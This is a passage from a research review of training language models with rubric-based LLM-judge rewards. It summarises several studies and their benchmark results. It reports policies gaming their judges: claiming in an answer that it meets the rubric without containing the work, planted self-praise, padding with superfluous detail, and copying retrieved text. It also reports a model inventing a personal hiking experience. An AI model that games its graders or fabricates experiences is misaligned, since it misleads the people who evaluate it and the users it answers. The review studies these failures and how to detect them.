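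The benchmark results also leave some doubt. The policy's score on the AdvancedIF benchmark rose from 51.4 to 58.1, but o3-mini graded it with the training judge's prompt. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow the instructions, the score went from 89.9 to 90.0, although a model that starts so high has little room to improve. Training with a reward based on the share of criteria met led to a lower overall score on AdvancedIF, 53.6. That comparison favors the all-or-nothing reward, since the benchmark counts only answers that meet every criterion.

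*OPD Before RL* (2026) found similar behavior with nothing planted. A baseline policy increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user wanted, and the judge could still give them high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini regrade the answers, with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. Requiring quotes seems a better safeguard than a list of forbidden phrases, because a sentence that says a derivation is complete contains no derivation to quote.

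This behavior has appeared with several policies and judges, so it is probably a common weakness of judge rewards. Its timing is harder to predict, since the self-praise that Wang and colleagues planted took more than 450 steps to take hold, while Ant Group's policy quickly learned to exploit its criteria.

Training does not always make answers longer. *Autorubric* trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 321 of the AdvancedIF prompts. The model's average rubric score on the other 81 rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while its answers became a third shorter. *Autorubric* also used those 81 prompts to choose the checkpoint, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated.

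### What a style rubric leaves out

Ant Group's finished model did better on writing and emotional intelligence. Its average over seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V3 at 68.1. But its score on a programming benchmark fell from 63.8 to 59.4. The team found that training only on creative and empathetic tasks lowered scores on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, by 5.9 points, so it taught instruction following first and creative work afterward.

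One of their showcase answers has a different problem, because it invents a personal experience. Asked when it had felt most alive, the trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. The untrained model had explained that it has no personal experiences and offered to help the user think about the question. The rubric for this style had criteria for an authentic voice, concrete detail and restrained emotion, but none against inventing experiences. A judge could therefore apply it perfectly and still reward a false answer, though some users may want a story.

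Huang and colleagues also had people score the Ant Group model's answers at scale. They write that standard benchmarks did not consistently reflect those scores, but they publish no figures from the human scoring.

### A research agent trained for thousands of steps

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that searches the web and scientific papers and then writes a report with citations. They started from Qwen3-8B, trained it to imitate about 16,000 examples, mostly from stronger models, and then used GRPO with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. GPT-4.1 wrote a permanent set of criteria for each prompt from search results. During training, GPT-4.1 also compared the policy's current answers and added new criteria, some of them penalties. For example, a penalty can target copying retrieved text word for word, which a policy might learn to do because it makes citations look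 accurate.

To show how this works, the team ran a small test on a single request for a survey paper, starting with one criterion. Some answers contained irrelevant Python code, which the criterion did not forbid. GPT-4.1 added a penalty for such code, which then became less common.

After each step, the system drops any added criterion on which all answers scored the same, and keeps those whose scores have the largest standard deviations. This suits GRPO, since such a uniform criterion can't affect the advantages. But the rule might also remove a penalty as soon as the fault disappears from a group of answers, and the policy could then relearn the fault until GPT-4.1 writes a new penalty. A criterion that the judge scores inconsistently also has a large standard deviation, so the system may be more likely to keep it.

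The long runs went better than most of the shorter experiments would suggest. The team tracked training for up to 4,000 steps and found that extended training was crucial, even on a benchmark where scores had looked flat at first. The final model averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks, up from 54.5 after imitation training alone. (The paper gives the earlier average as 53.9, but its four scores average 54.5.) Its HealthBench score rose from 38.1 to 52.8. Some of the benchmarks use Google models as judges, so the gains weren't limited to OpenAI judges.

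The added criteria explain only part of this. Removing them lowered scores by up to two points, although the gap widened as training went on. The permanent criteria may also have helped, because 56% stated a specific fact that an answer should contain, compared with 22% of criteria written without a search. Such criteria are harder for a policy to satisfy with vague text. In the medical experiments, however, a decline appeared only when judges didn't see the rubric. The four benchmarks grade answers with rubrics, so they might not reveal a similar decline.

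Replacing the GPT models with Qwen3-8B as both the judge and the writer of the criteria lowered the policy's average score after 1,000 steps only slightly, from 59.6 to 58.3. By contrast, in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, all three policies collapsed with Qwen3-8B as the judge, including one that started as the same model. So neither using this judge nor using a judge from the policy's own model family inevitably leads to collapse. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to identify why one policy held up and the others didn't.

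Training reward was a poor way to compare runs. A policy that skipped the imitation stage earned a higher reward than the main policy but did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suggest that when all the answers in a group are poor, the judge may choose between them on superficial features. Within a run, reward and benchmark scores usually rose together, but some changes in reward came from neither the policy nor the judge. The reward fell when the team ran out of search credits, which happened several times, and it jumped at about step 2,000, after they restarted the run.

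### What large developers disclose

DeepSeek has used judge rewards in its main models since at least 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model judged its own answers to open-ended questions by taking a vote among several of its verdicts. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, using six votes raised its average accuracy from 87.0% to 89.6%. Accuracy on reasoning rose most, from 84.3% to 89.2%, while accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at 96.9%. But six votes from one model will share its preferences, and RewardBench doesn't measure what a policy would learn from them.

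For DeepSeek-V4, according to Shan and Shao, the company used training data with rubrics and a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. The rewards reach the finished model indirectly. As *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains, the developers first train separate experts for areas such as maths and coding, using imitation and reinforcement learning. They then train a single model to match more than ten of these experts by minimising

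$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is expert $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The final model writes the answers, and training pulls its probabilities for each token towards those of the experts.

A judge's errors can still affect the final model, even though no judge's score appears in this formula. If an expert has learned to praise its own answers, the final model is likely to copy that habit along with the expert's skills. But this stage has no reward that the final model could increase by praising itself more than the expert did.

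In their survey, Shan and Shao also find signs of rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3. GLM-5's developers, for instance, list criteria for chat and role-play that include expressiveness, creativity and consistency over long dialogues. Shan and Shao write that such practices are often only partially documented. Outsiders therefore have limited ability to tell how much these models' training relied on judges or which safeguards made a difference.

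### Research plans rated by researchers

Most of the evidence on policies trained with judge rewards comes from other models' grades, but Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate such a policy in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. The team, mostly at Meta, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans. Language models extracted 6,872 research goals, each with a ten-criterion rubric, from machine-learning papers, and a frozen copy of the starting model served as the judge.

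The judge was too lenient at first, so the researchers told it to list a plan's weaknesses before grading. For each criterion, it also had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws and being efficient in cost and effort. The criterion counted as met only if the judge found no violation. Because plans had grown much longer in early experiments, the researchers also penalized any plan over 750 words.

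Twenty-five machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, then compared the trained and untrained models' plans for 100 goals. Three experts assessed the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

| What the experts compared | Share won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness of the investigation | 72.5% |
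| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that training with a judge no stronger than the policy can improve the policy's human ratings, at least when the judge has a rubric taken from a real paper. The word limit makes it unlikely that the experts just preferred longer plans. The average rating rose only modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. Goel and colleagues also cite earlier work in which human evaluators found gains from training with rubric judges.

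The losses on feasibility match a known fault in the training judge. During training, it rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while a stronger judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, rated them as getting worse. The experts' later ratings support Claude's, so comparing the two judges had correctly identified the problem.

The two judges' overall scores began to diverge around step 120. The training judge's score kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose with it, and later plans contained superfluous details that may have led the training judge to score them too highly. The researchers therefore used the checkpoint from step 100. The 70% preference applies to this checkpoint, which they chose with help from a stronger judge, and no experts rated the later plans.

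A panel of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet also preferred the trained models, with relative gains of 12 to 22% across machine learning, medicine and other sciences, so the gains at step 100 also appeared with stronger judges. On individual comparisons, however, the panel's majority agreed only weakly with the experts' majority (a kappa of 0.297).

Part of the reason may be that the experts often disagreed with each other. They were unanimous on 33 goals, and on 31 of those they chose the trained model. If each expert had independently chosen the trained model with probability 0.7 on every goal, they would have been unanimous on about 37. Tied ratings might account for some of the difference. But if the experts' choices on individual plans were this noisy, no judge could have matched them closely, and their overall preference is much more reliable than any single choice.

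Smaller experiments tested parts of the method on a 4-billion-parameter policy, with Claude as the grader. The share of criteria met rose from 12.0% to 21.7% with a 4-billion-parameter judge and to 23.3% with the 30-billion-parameter one, which had twice as many training steps. Removing the KL penalty raised it further, to 29.7%. The researchers looked for reward hacking in the plans and saw no obvious signs, but these runs lasted only 200 steps.

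Goel and colleagues point out that a developer training a frontier model would have no stronger model to choose the checkpoint, so human experts would have to make that choice. Their single comparison of two models took 225 hours of expert time.
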